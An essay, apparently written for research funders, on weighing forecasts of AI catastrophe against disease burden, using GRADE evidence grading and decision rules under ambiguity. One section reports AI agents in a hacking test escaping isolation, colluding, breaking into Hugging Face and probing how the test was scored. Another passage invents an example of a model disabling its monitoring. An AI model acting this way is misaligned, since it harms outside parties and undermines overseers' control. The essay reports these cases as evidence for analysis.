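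The panel then judges separately how strongly to recommend the drug. A strong recommendation means that nearly all well-informed patients would want the treatment, while a weak or conditional one means that most would but a minority would reasonably refuse. Andrews and colleagues base this judgement on the balance of benefits and harms, the certainty of the evidence, how patients value the outcomes, and cost. Good evidence can therefore lead to a weak recommendation, for example when some older patients with lymphoma would accept the side effects of chemotherapy for a chance of living longer and others wouldn't.

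Low certainty usually leads to a weak recommendation, since a panel that doubts the size of the benefits can rarely be confident that they outweigh the harms. But no study can show a panel how to value the outcomes. One panel on blood-thinning drugs assumed that patients would value preventing one stroke as much as avoiding three serious stomach or bowel bleeds. *Evidence vs Consensus in Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Djulbegovic and Guyatt, 2019) rejects the distinction between evidence-based and consensus-based guidelines, partly because both kinds need people to agree on judgements like this.

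### Expert evidence and expert opinion

GRADE has no starting level for expert opinion. Schünemann, Zhang and Oxman explain in *Distinguishing opinion from evidence in guidelines* that opinion isn't a type of evidence. An expert's observations are evidence, and an opinion is the conclusion the expert draws from them. For example, a surgeon gives evidence by reporting that they operated on 100 patients with prostate cancer and none died of it. The surgeon's claim that the operation works is an opinion, which other people can't assess without knowing the observations behind it.

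They recommend that panels collect expert evidence on structured forms before they meet, and appraise it as they would research. The developers of a guideline on a rare and dangerous clotting disorder did this. They asked experts how many patients they had seen and how well treatments had worked, treated the answers as a case series, and rated the certainty very low. They still used the answers, because doctors were otherwise choosing treatments based on their memories of even fewer patients.

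By this standard, an AI expert's 3% estimate is an opinion. A researcher's report that a model had disabled its monitoring software in 12 of 200 tests, to invent an example, would be evidence. A funder could ask forecasters to submit such observations with their estimates, which would at least show where two forecasters had relied on the same facts.

It would not remove the need for opinion, though. A panel can ignore the surgeon's conclusion and draw its own from the 100 cases, but a funder that ignores the forecasters' probabilities would have to form its own opinion of how likely a catastrophe is from the same scattered observations. WHO was in a similar position when it relied on experts' percentages for foodborne disease.

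Guideline writers are also less strict in practice than the hierarchies suggest. *The Semmelweis Framework* reports that about two-thirds of guideline organisations use expert opinion, mainly where evidence is lacking. *Utilization of expert opinion in infectious diseases clinical guidelines* found that 32 of 66 guidelines allowed expert opinion. Half of those 32 ranked it level with low-quality or very low-quality studies, so its rank varies between guidelines.

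### Strong recommendations from weak evidence

Andrews and colleagues generally discourage strong recommendations when certainty is low, but they list five situations in which one may be justified.

| Situation | Example | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Weak evidence of benefit when a life is in danger | Plasma or vitamin K for a patient on warfarin who has bleeding in the skull | For |
| Weak evidence of benefit, strong evidence of harm or very high cost | Whole-body scans to look for cancer | Against |
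| Weak evidence that two options work equally well, strong evidence that one does less harm | Clearing a stomach infection, rather than radiotherapy or surgery, for an early stomach lymphoma | For the less harmful option |
| Strong evidence that two options work equally well, weak evidence that one does more harm | Some blood pressure drugs in pregnancy | Against the one that may do more harm |
| Strong evidence of modest benefit, weak evidence of possible catastrophic harm | Testosterone for men who have or may have prostate cancer | Against |

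In all five, the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved it wrong.

The entry on catastrophic harm, which seems the most relevant to AI, supports a different decision from the one a funder faces. It covers when a panel should advise against a treatment that might be disastrous. The equivalent for AI would be advice not to build or release a system whose benefits are modest. A funder considering safety research decides whether to pay for the research, not whether anyone builds the system. Many people would also dispute that the benefits of AI are modest.

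Safety research is closer to treating someone whose life is in danger, since it might help and the alternative could be fatal. But the patient with bleeding in the skull is certainly in danger and only the value of the treatment is in doubt, whereas with AI people also disagree about the danger. And if the money would otherwise go to malaria, the decision is more like the one about whole-body scans, where the benefit is uncertain and the downside is well documented. So the same list can support funding the research or refusing it, depending on what the funder would give up.

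Guideline writers also use these exceptions often. Chong, Sharp and colleagues (2023), in *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence*, examined eight Irish national guidelines and found 151 strong recommendations. For 96 of them, or 64%, the certainty was low or very low, or the panel had no studies. Where there was some weak evidence, the researchers could match most of the recommendations to one of the five situations, usually danger to life, but matched none to catastrophic harm. None of the panels had stated which situation applied. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce, so the high proportion is understandable. But a funder relying on an exception should state which one before deciding, because it's easy to find one afterwards.

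### The argument for excluding forecasts

The argument for excluding forecasts of AI catastrophe is that they are opinions, which rank below every kind of study, while disease burden is a measurement. On this view, a funder that trusts good evidence over bad should not let the forecasts compete with disease for money.

The forecasts are clearly opinions, but the claim about their ranking is weaker, because researchers built the hierarchies to grade evidence about what treatments do. Australia's National Health and Medical Research Council introduced a four-level hierarchy for that purpose in 1999. *Extending an evidence hierarchy to include topics other than treatment* (Merlin, Weston and Tooher, 2009) describes how people then applied it to questions it did not suit, such as how accurate a test is or how a disease will progress. A working party wrote separate rankings for treatment, diagnosis,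 prognosis, causes of disease and screening, because the best type of study depends on the question. For example, researchers cannot randomly assign patients a good or bad prognosis, so they follow a group of patients and record what happens.

Prognosis is the nearest medical equivalent to a forecast, but it depends on following a group of patients, and there is no group of civilisations that have built advanced AI. This lack of past cases is a real objection to the forecasts, and a hierarchy designed for forecasting would probably count it heavily. No randomised trial could answer the question, so the absence of trials is not an objection.

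A panel applying GRADE's criteria would almost certainly also rate the 2022 tournament's forecasts very low. The forecasts are at risk of bias from self-selection and question wording, inconsistent between the two groups, and imprecise within each. They are also indirect, because everything the forecasters have observed differs from the event they are forecasting.

Multiplying a subjective probability of AI catastrophe by the world's population gives an estimate of expected deaths that can be no more certain than the probability, even though demographers know the population to within a few percent. Reviewers followed similar reasoning in *Benefits and harms of annual, biennial, or triennial breast cancer mammography screening*. When they applied GRADE to computer models, they started from the least certain of each model's main inputs.

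Disease burden estimates rank higher than forecasts of AI catastrophe, but often by less than the word "measurement" implies. *Certainty of the Global Burden of Disease 2019 Modelled Prevalence Estimates* (Muñoz Laguna, Puhan and colleagues, 2023) used GRADE to rate the Global Burden of Disease figures for low back pain, neck pain and knee osteoarthritis in five countries, and found that their certainty was low. Three of the countries had no original study of neck pain behind their figures, and three had none of knee osteoarthritis. One study listed as Australian was actually Austrian. These conditions kill almost nobody, and figures for deaths in countries with complete registers would surely get a better rating. Still, a funder that excluded everything with a low rating would have to exclude some disease burden estimates too.

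Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion would not follow. A GRADE rating describes how much confidence to place in an estimate and does not change its size. Treating the expected deaths from AI as zero because the evidence is poor replaces a badly supported number with one that is no better supported. GRADE's practice would be to publish the estimate with its rating, so that readers see "390,000 to 3.1 million a year, very low certainty" next to malaria's 610,000 deaths.

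A better argument for exclusion is that funders don't know how much the money would achieve. GRADE was designed to judge claims about the effects of an intervention, so a funder can fairly apply it to the claim that a research grant would make catastrophe less likely. Trials have shown that vaccines prevent measles, but no comparable evidence shows how much a million dollars of AI safety research reduces the risk of extinction. Funders would still lack that evidence even if everyone agreed that the risk was 3%.

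### Models against data in the COVID-19 pandemic

Epidemiologists had their own dispute about models and evidence in early 2020, when governments needed advice before good data existed. In a report published on 16 March, a team at Imperial College London used a model to estimate that an unchecked epidemic would kill 2.2 million people in the United States. The next day John Ioannidis, a Stanford epidemiologist known for exposing weak research, warned on the health news site STAT that governments were making enormous decisions with unreliable data.

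His best data came from the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, where seven of about 700 infected people had died. Most of the passengers were elderly, so he adjusted for age and allowed for other uncertainties, which gave a death rate between 0.05% and 1% for the general population. He calculated that if 1% of Americans caught the virus and 0.3% of those infected died, there would be about 10,000 deaths.

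Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, replied on the same site that governments already knew enough to act. Nobody knew how many people had caught the virus or what share of them became severely ill. But doctors in Wuhan and northern Italy could see that the product of the two, the number of severe cases, was large enough to overwhelm hospitals.

In *Models v. Evidence*, an essay in *Boston Review* that May, the philosopher of medicine Jonathan Fuller interpreted the dispute as a clash between two traditions in epidemiology. In his account, public health epidemiologists combine theory, models and many kinds of data because they have to act. Clinical epidemiologists, whose tradition produced evidence-based medicine, care most about the quality of each study and are suspicious of models. Fuller thought the pandemic required both traditions. Lipsitch and Ioannidis each replied in the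 magazine that good scientists use all the evidence, although Ioannidis remained much more critical of the models.

The United States recorded its 10,000th death within three weeks of Ioannidis's article, and eventually more than a million. Neither figure was a straightforward prediction, since he offered his as an illustration and the Imperial figure assumed that nobody would change their behaviour. But his figure was too low mainly because far more than 1% of people caught the virus. The cruise ship data could not show how far the virus would spread, but epidemic theory gave good reason to expect that a new virus would infect a large share of a population with no immunity.

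So a model can deserve more weight than the available data, and *Developing WHO guidelines* argues for formally including evidence from mathematical models in WHO's recommendations. This precedent offers AI forecasters limited support, because they have no equivalent of the well-tested theory or the full hospitals that Lipsitch could point to.

### The dispute over evidence-based AI policy

In 2024, opponents of SB 1047, a California bill on catastrophic risks from AI, objected that its sponsors had little scientific evidence of such risks. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill and called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". That year, in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy*, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers proposed a high standard of evidence for any policy that commits a government heavily. They also wanted a blueprint that would match possible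 future findings to policy responses.

Transformer, a publication about AI policy, pointed out that this resembles the "if-then commitments" some AI safety researchers had already proposed. For example, if tests show that a model could replace an expert adviser on biological weapons, its developer must prevent people from stealing it or using it that way. People can agree on such a commitment even if they disagree about whether any model will ever have that ability.

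Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that a high standard of evidence would lead governments to systematically neglect some risks. Researchers study what they can measure, companies choose what to disclose, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. Nine successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%, by the reasoning behind the 3/*n* rule.

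They also argue that industries have used calls for more evidence to delay action, and quote a doctor who urged the US Congress in 1965 to wait for proof about tobacco. They add that five of Bommasani's co-authors had business affiliations that the article did not list. A note was later added to the article to say that some affiliations were missing. These are good reasons to ask who benefits from delay, but the tobacco comparison is unfair in one respect. By 1965 researchers had followed large groups of smokers and counted their deaths from lung cancer, and no such count exists for an AI catastrophe.

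Casper and colleagues' most useful contribution is to distinguish substantive regulation from process regulation. They accept that thin evidence can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems. Process regulation governs how developers work, for example by making them register large models, report serious incidents or let outsiders assess the risks. It produces evidence, so a lack of evidence is a reason to introduce it sooner. Casper and colleagues think its costs are negligible next to the risks.

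The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest, since Bommasani and colleagues also called for incident reporting and a registry. Both positions are compatible with funding research that produces evidence about AI risk. But the claim about negligible costs doesn't apply to funding. Registering a model takes a company some paperwork, whereas money spent on a grant could have gone to another project.

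The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evidence dilemma". Governments may adopt measures that don't work if they act early, but may leave people unprotected if they wait for conclusive evidence. The dilemma is milder for a research funder, which can stop renewing grants more easily than a legislature can repeal a law. How much evidence is enough also depends on how bad a mistake would be, and judging that involves values as much as data.

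### What researchers have observed so far

Any argument that AI will cause a catastrophe is a chain of steps, and researchers now have data on some of them. One common argument is that AI will help untrained people make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested the early part of this argument with 153 novices, who attempted laboratory tasks similar to those involved in producing a virus. The researchers randomly assigned them to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

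Those percentages represent four and five people. With so few successes, a standard calculation shows that the result is compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a fifth or nearly tripling it. The AI group did somewhat better on most individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant.

The trial starts at high certainty because it is randomised. It loses a level for imprecision and at least one more for indirectness, because the models date from mid-2025 and newer ones are much more capable. That leaves low certainty about what AI can do for novices today. The trial is good evidence that the models of that time did not turn most beginners into competent virologists. It provides no evidence on how much AI helps trained scientists, who may be the more dangerous users.

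A different argument is that AI systems will act against their developers' wishes and escape their control. In July 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. METR investigated and reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. It concluded that they seemed mainly to be trying to find out how the test was scored.

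In GRADE's terms this is a case report, which would be very weak evidence about a treatment because it has no comparison group. But a single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and this one shows that AI agents can leave a test, work together and break into a real company without permission. It doesn't show how often this happens, which would require counting similar tests that ended without a break-in. Nor does it show that AI systems would try to harm people, or that they could resist a determined effort to stop them. OpenAI moved to contain the agents once it had identified them, which by its own account was a week after the attack ended.

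| Step in the argument | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| AI helps novices with dangerous laboratory work | One randomised trial with mid-2025 models, which found no significant difference |
| Someone uses that help to make and release a dangerous pathogen | No known case |
| AI agents break into outside systems without permission | At least one well-documented incident |
| AI systems stay out of control despite serious efforts to stop them | No known case |
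| Either route kills a large share of humanity | No known case |

Evidence about one step can change a forecast without settling the disagreement between forecasters. Suppose an expert and a superforecaster both thought there was a 50% chance that AI agents would ever break into a company on their own, and that AI could cause extinction only if they did. Once they learn of the break-in, both should double their forecasts, from 3% to 6% and from 0.38% to 0.76%. The superforecaster would now rank AI extinction above malaria, but the expert's forecast would still be about eight times as high because they disagree about the later steps. If both had already been 95% sure of a break-in, their forecasts would rise only to about 3.2% and 0.4%, and the superforecaster would still rank malaria above AI extinction.

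## Decisions when the probability itself is unknown

A funder could study every forecast and still be unable to say whether the chance that AI causes human extinction is nearer 0.01% or 12%. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing in this position. A cautious rule can favour either AI risk or malaria, depending on what the funder applies it to, even though epidemiologists can estimate malaria's death toll.

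### Risk and uncertainty

In 1921 the economist Frank Knight argued that people use the word "risk" too loosely. He kept it for chances people can measure and used "uncertainty" for those they can't. John Maynard Keynes made a similar distinction. His examples of uncertainty included the price of copper in twenty years, of which he wrote "we simply do not know".

The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, distinguishes pure uncertainty, where nobody can put limits on the probability, from bounded uncertainty, where the probability lies within a known range. Economists usually call the second kind ambiguity, meaning uncertainty about which probability is correct. The range from 0.01% to 12% is bounded uncertainty. Its upper end is the upper quartile of the AI experts' forecasts in the 2022 tournament, and its lower end is an estimate that someone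 far more sceptical than the median superforecaster might give.

Some economists think Knight's distinction between risk and uncertainty is meaningless. Milton Friedman held that we may treat people as if they gave every conceivable event a probability, because their choices imply one. Sunstein replies that we could also work out probabilities from the choices his two Labradors make about cars and strangers, but the dogs can still face real uncertainty. Similarly, a funder that chooses malaria over AI has acted as though the risk of extinction were low, but its choice doesn't show that it had grounds for thinking so.

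One way to get a single number is to treat every probability in the range as equally likely. Sunstein calls this arbitrary, and the result does depend on how the range is divided. If every percentage between 0.01% and 12% is equally likely, the average is about 6%. If every order of magnitude is equally likely, so that 0.01–0.1% gets the same weight as 0.1–1%, the average is about 1.7%. Each method is meant to assume nothing, but the first gives more than three times as many expected deaths as the second.

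### Ellsberg's urn

Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, devised a thought experiment to show that people treat ambiguity differently from a known risk. In the version described by Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *The Subjective Approach to Ambiguity*, an urn contains 120 balls. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in an unknown ratio. Someone will draw one ball, and each of these bets pays $10 if it wins:

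| Bet | Winning balls |
|---|---|
| Black | 40 |
| Red | 0 to 80 |
| Black or yellow | 40 to 120 |
| Red or yellow | 80 |

Many people would rather bet on black than on red, and would rather bet on "red or yellow" than on "black or yellow". If their choices came from probabilities, the first preference would mean that

P(black) > P(red)

and the second would mean that

P(red) + P(yellow) > P(black) + P(yellow)

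Subtracting P(yellow) from both sides of the second line leaves P(red) > P(black), which contradicts the first line. So no single set of probabilities can explain both choices. These people prefer the bets where they know the number of winning balls. In *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, Ellsberg (1961) described such behaviour as deliberate and orderly, and argued that a simple decision rule could capture it.

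### Rules for choosing

The standard rule is expected utility. The chooser gives each possible state of the world one probability, multiplies it by the utility (the value) of what the option delivers in that state, and adds up the results:

EU(*f*) = Σ *p*(*s*) × *u*(*f*(*s*))

Here *f* is the option, *s* is a state, *p*(*s*) is its probability and *u* measures utility. Someone who assumes that 40 of the balls are red will value the bets on black and on red equally.

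In 1989 Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*, set out a rule for people who can't settle on one probability. The chooser keeps a whole set of them, *C*, works out the expected utility of an option under each, and judges the option by the lowest result:

V(*f*) = min EU*ₚ*(*f*), over all *p* in *C*

This is extremely cautious, because only the worst probability counts. A weighted rule, which Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022), in *On the desire to make a difference*, use for their examples, also takes account of the best one. The chooser puts a weight α, between 0 and 1, on the worst case and the rest on the best case:

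V(*f*) = α × min EU*ₚ*(*f*) + (1 − α) × max EU*ₚ*(*f*)

With α = 1 this is the maxmin rule. A chooser with α above 0.5 is averse to ambiguity.

Both rules ignore everything between the extremes. The smooth model of Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, includes all the candidate probabilities. The chooser gives each one a weight μ(*p*), which states how likely it is to be the right one, and passes each expected utility through a function φ before averaging:

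V(*f*) = Σ μ(*p*) × φ(EU*ₚ*(*f*))

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected utility with an averaged probability. If φ flattens as it rises, like a square root, low results lower the average by more than high ones raise it, so the chooser avoids ambiguity. As ambiguity aversion becomes infinite, the model approaches maxmin.

The table shows the results of applying all four rules to the urn, assuming that utility equals dollars and α is 0.75. For the smooth rule, the chooser uses a square root and thinks the urn is equally likely to contain 0 or 80 red balls, and the results are converted back into dollars.

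| Bet | Expected utility, 40 red balls | Maxmin | Weighted | Smooth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 | $3.33 |
| Red | $3.33 | $0 | $1.67 | $1.67 |
| Black or yellow | $6.67 | $3.33 | $5.00 | $6.22 |
| Red or yellow | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 | $6.67 |

Every rule except expected utility reproduces the choices Ellsberg described.

The smooth model needs more information than the others, since a funder has to say how likely it is that the "right" probability is 12%. That makes sense for an urn, because someone could tip out the balls and count them. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, study the special case where the chooser believes that data could reveal the true probabilities. No data could reveal the true probability of AI extinction before the event, and it's not obvious that a one-off event has one.

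### Two grants

Suppose that a funder can afford one of two grants. Grant A saves 200 lives for certain. Grant B pays for research that we stipulate will cut the risk of AI extinction by one millionth of whatever that risk is. With a world population of 8 billion and a risk of *r*, B saves

8,000,000,000 × *r* × 0.000001 = 8,000*r*

expected lives, which is 0.8 if the risk is 0.01% and 960 if it is 12%.

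A funder who uses a single probability should choose B if the risk *r* is above 2.5%, because 8,000*r* is then more than 200. The AI experts' median of 3% gives 240 lives and favours B, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38% gives about 30 and favours A.

A funder who applies maxmin to the lives each grant saves would choose A, because its worst case is 200 lives and B's is 0.8. Under the weighted rule, B's value is 0.8α + 960(1 − α), which is more than 200 when α is below about 0.79. So even a funder who puts three-quarters of the weight on the worst case would choose B.

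But the funder could apply the same rules to the final state of the world, meaning the expected number of people alive after the grant. The worst case is then a 12% risk of extinction, whichever grant the funder makes. At that risk, the expected number of survivors is 7,040,000,200 with grant A and 7,040,000,960 with grant B, so maxmin picks B. (These figures ignore the chance that the people saved by A would die in the extinction. Including it would slightly favour B.) The answer flips because a higher risk makes B more valuable even though it lowers the expected number of survivors.

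The weighted rule reverses in the same way. Applied to the final state of the world, it picks B if α is *above* about 0.21. A funder with α between 0.21 and 0.79 would therefore choose B on both readings, and only a funder outside that range has to decide which reading to use.

For the smooth model, suppose the funder considers only two possible risks, 0.01% and 12%. The table shows how confident the funder must be in the higher figure to choose B.

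| φ | Value of B if both risks are equally likely | Confidence needed, judging lives saved | Confidence needed, judging the final state |
|---|---|---|---|
| *x* (no aversion) | 480 lives | 21% | 21% |
| √*x* | 254 lives | 44% | 20% |
| ln *x* | 28 lives | 78% | 19% |

Greater aversion to ambiguity makes B much harder to justify by the lives it saves, but slightly easier to justify by the resulting state of the world.

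Aversion to ambiguity alone doesn't justify preferring problems with a measured burden. A funder that cites this aversion also has to say whether it dislikes not knowing what its grant will achieve or not knowing how much danger people are in.

### When the grant's effect is unknown

The example unfairly favors B by assuming that the research works. Real research might do nothing or backfire, for example by helping developers build dangerous systems sooner. Suppose that B could raise the risk by one millionth as easily as lower it. B's worst case is then 960 additional expected deaths, and maxmin picks A on either reading. The weighted rule picks B only if α is below about 0.40 when applied to lives saved, and picks A for every α when applied to the final state of the world.

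Expected utility doesn't rule B out so firmly. At the AI experts' median risk of 3%, B would save 240 expected lives if the research helps and lose 240 if it does harm. The funder should then choose B only if it is at least 92% sure that the research helps. At a risk of 12%, being 61% sure would be enough.

Buchak (2023), in *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?*, reaches a similar result in a more general setting. She compares a health programme that is certain to do a little good with "existential insurance" of equal expected value, which lowers the probability of a massively bad event. The donor doesn't know exactly how much the insurance lowers that probability. A donor who is averse to ambiguity but otherwise neutral about risk prefers the health programme.

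Aversion to risk pushes the other way. In Buchak's theory, a donor who avoids risk gives extra weight to what happens if things go badly, and insurance does its good there. To put numbers on this, suppose that the world has utility −100 with a 5% chance, 100 with a 5% chance, and 0 otherwise. The donor starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by the *square* of the chance of doing at least that well:

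−100 + 100 × 0.95² + 100 × 0.05² = −9.5

Lowering the chance of the bad event from 5% to 4% replaces 0.95 with 0.96 and raises the total by 1.91. The health programme, which has the same expected value, raises it by 1.00.

A donor can have both attitudes at once. If the insurance might lower the chance of the bad event by anything from 0.5 to 1.5 percentage points, it adds between 0.95 and 2.87 for the same donor. Pure maxmin would then narrowly favour the health programme, but any α below about 0.975 would favour the insurance, so a funder's being "cautious" doesn't settle which grant it should make.

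Measured health programmes also have some ambiguity. Buchak cites an estimate by the charity evaluator GiveWell that the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bed nets, prevents a death for every $2,676 to $7,458 it spends. A million dollars would therefore prevent between 134 and 374 deaths. That is less than a threefold range, compared with a 1,200-fold range for grant B, which doesn't yet include doubt about whether the research works.

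Splitting the money doesn't always help. Dividing it equally between A and B would save between about 100 and 580 expected lives, so the worst case is still worse than with A alone. But Buchak shows that dividing a budget reduces ambiguity when the unknown probabilities constrain each other. Suppose two research programmes rely on rival theories of how AI becomes dangerous, exactly one of which is right, and each programme would save 400 lives if its theory is right. If each theory has between a 25% and 75% chance of being right, funding one programme saves between 100 and 300 expected lives. Giving each programme half the money saves 200, whichever theory is right. This only works if the two theories cover all the possibilities, which is a strong assumption about AI.

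### Wanting to make a difference

Greaves and her colleagues ask which reading of the rules a benevolent donor should use. They suspect that many people who prefer global health to reducing extinction risk are averse to uncertainty about the difference *they* make, and mistake that aversion for caution about how the world turns out.

Their clearest argument concerns risk. Suppose a coin toss will leave the world with a value of 10 on heads and 0 on tails if a donor does nothing. A steady option adds 10 either way, for totals of 20 and 10. A risky option adds nothing on heads and 22 on tails, for totals of 10 and 22. Both options give an even chance of a total of 10, but the other possible total is 22 for the risky option and 20 for the steady one. A donor who cares about the state of the world should therefore choose the risky option, while one who dislikes the chance of personally achieving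 nothing may choose the steady one.

Greaves and colleagues accept that aversion to ambiguity about the difference one personally makes doesn't have to lead to this mistake. But this aversion can make a group of donors do worse than they could. In their example, one urn contains 50 black and 50 red balls, and another contains 100 balls in an unknown mix of the two colours. Someone will draw one ball from each. Two donors each choose an urn. One wins if the ball from her urn is black, and the other wins if hers is red. A win saves 10 lives on the known urn and slightly more, say 10.5, on the unknown urn.

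If both donors choose the unknown urn, exactly one of them wins, so together they save 10.5 lives for certain, compared with 10 if both choose the known urn. Yet both will choose the known urn if each thinks the chance of black in the unknown urn is between 40% and 60% and puts a weight of more than 0.62 on the worst case for her own bet.

The same thing could happen if several funders each rejected ambiguous AI safety grants that would be reliable as a group. But the example depends on one bet being certain to win, and nobody can promise that one of several safety projects will work. The argument shows what is odd about judging each grant separately, but it gives weaker support for the claim that funders are making this mistake about AI.

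Another problem with judging a grant by the difference it makes is that the choice can depend on which grant is the default, even when the facts are the same. With the two grants from earlier, if the money goes to A by default, switching to B changes the expected number of lives saved by anything from −199 to +760, so a funder using maxmin stays with A. If the money goes to B by default, switching to A changes the number by anything from −760 to +199, so the funder stays with B. *Better difference-making views*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, raises the related objection that aversion to risk in the difference one makes privileges the default and can lead to inaction.

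Greaves and colleagues argue that caring about the difference one makes isn't pure benevolence, but they don't claim it is always wrong. They suggest that people may care about it because they want their lives to be meaningful. A foundation has no life to make meaningful, so it would need another reason, such as having to show its donors what their money achieved.

### Information and changes of plan

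Al-Najjar and Weinstein attack ambiguity aversion more directly. They accept that Ellsberg's choices look sensible when people make them once, but argue that such choices lead to absurd behaviour when people learn something between decisions.

A maxmin chooser will pick between "red or yellow" and "black or yellow" after hearing whether the ball is yellow. At the start, "red or yellow" is worth $6.67 and "black or yellow" is worth $3.33, so the chooser plans to take "red or yellow". If the ball is yellow, both bets pay. If it isn't, the ball is one of 40 black balls and 0 to 80 red ones, so the chance of black is at least one-third and the chance of red could be zero. The chooser then switches to "black or yellow", the bet that was worth less at the start.

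Someone who doesn't foresee this might pay a small fee to choose later and end up with "black or yellow" minus the fee, when they could have had that bet for free. Someone who does foresee it would pay up to $3.33 to avoid hearing whether the ball is yellow, because they would then be tempted to switch.

A third person might stick to the plan, but then their choice between red and black depends on whether yellow would have won, even after they know that the ball isn't yellow. In Al-Najjar and Weinstein's version, a person can pay $3 in advance to make yellow a winning colour. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, they bet on red if they paid and on black if they didn't. The $3 can't be recovered by then, so it shouldn't affect the choice.

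Refusing free information would be particularly awkward for a research funder that may be deciding whether to pay for better evidence about AI risk. The news that the ball isn't yellow is true and relevant, yet it turns a bet with a known two-thirds chance of winning into one whose chance could be anywhere from zero to two-thirds. A study of AI risk could likewise leave the probability less certain if it ruled out the scenarios forecasters understood best.

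Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that turning down free information results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. This reply has some merit, because a maxmin chooser who refuses information is protecting a plan they have reason to prefer. Theorists have also found sets of probabilities for which maxmin avoids these reversals, provided the chooser knows in advance what they will learn and when. Still, the objection is a strong reason for a funder not to use maxmin as a standing policy for a series of grants and studies, though it doesn't establish which single probability to use instead.

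Al-Najjar and Weinstein also suggest that Ellsberg's choices feel right because people carry a habit from ordinary life into the experiments. In ordinary life, someone who offers you a bet on unknown odds may have rigged them, so it is sensible to be wary, but in the experiments nobody can rig the urn. A grant application is more like ordinary life. If the applicants for grant B also supply the estimates of the risk and of how far their work would reduce it, a funder can reasonably be suspicious of their figures.

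### When maximin is reasonable

Regulators are similarly tempted to concentrate on the worst case when they can't estimate its probability. In *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2022), Farber gives runaway AI as an example of a catastrophe whose likelihood is hard or impossible to quantify, and warns that ignoring such outcomes could seriously distort a cost-benefit analysis. But in *Maximin* (2020), Sunstein argues that eliminating the worst case is generally a bad rule for regulation because it is likely to reduce well-being, although it becomes attractive under certain conditions.

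The philosopher John Rawls gave the best-known conditions for using the maximin rule, which favors the option with the least bad worst outcome. He thought it made most sense when people can't assign reliable probabilities, care little about gains beyond the minimum they can guarantee, and could hardly accept the worst outcomes of the other options. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner illustrates this with a choice between two gambles. One will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the other will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the odds, the extra $50 isn't worth the danger. Gardiner adds that the threat has to be realistic, because otherwise people could use the rule to justify precautions against anything they can imagine.

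Sunstein mainly worries that real choices rarely meet the condition of caring little for the gains. Eliminating the worst cases from AI would also mean losing what he calls "extraordinary gains" in money, health and safety. He rejects the common objection that maximin assumes an infinite aversion to risk, because under pure uncertainty there are no probabilities to be averse to. But he accepts that the objection is partly right when the uncertainty is bounded. If people know that the probability of a terrible outcome is between 0.02% and 0.05%, maximin could require enormous sacrifices because it takes no account of how small those numbers are.

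He concludes that the decision should depend on how bad the worst case is compared with the other bad outcomes, and on what people lose by guarding against it. The worst case that grant B guards against is extinction, which is clearly far worse than the alternatives. But funding B would mean giving up the 200 lives that A would save, a significant loss, and would take only a millionth off the probability of extinction. The arguments of Rawls and Gardiner are about avoiding a disaster, and they give much less support to making one very slightly less likely.

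When uncertainty is bounded, Sunstein recommends breakeven analysis, which asks whether an option is worth its cost even at the unfavourable end of the range. Grant B fails this test against A because it saves only 0.8 expected lives when the risk is 0.01%. If it cut the risk by at least 250 millionths of its value, it would pass, saving at least 200 expected lives anywhere in the range. A funder with good evidence of an effect that large could choose B without knowing whether the risk was 0.01% or 12%.

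## When the model behind a probability may be wrong

Each forecast in a range such as 0.01% to 12% comes from reasoning that may contain a mistake. Allowing for mistakes raises extremely low probabilities and lowers extremely high ones, so it doesn't always make a funder more sceptical of AI risk. It can also lower a high estimate of how much good a grant will do.

### The flawed-argument formula

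Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a scientific report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion. They point out that this is only the probability of catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. If X means that the catastrophe happens and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

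Suppose the argument has a one in a thousand chance of containing a serious flaw, and that if it does, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001

The resulting probability is about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term, so if the catastrophe did happen, a flaw in the report would be a far more likely explanation than a one-in-a-billion accident.

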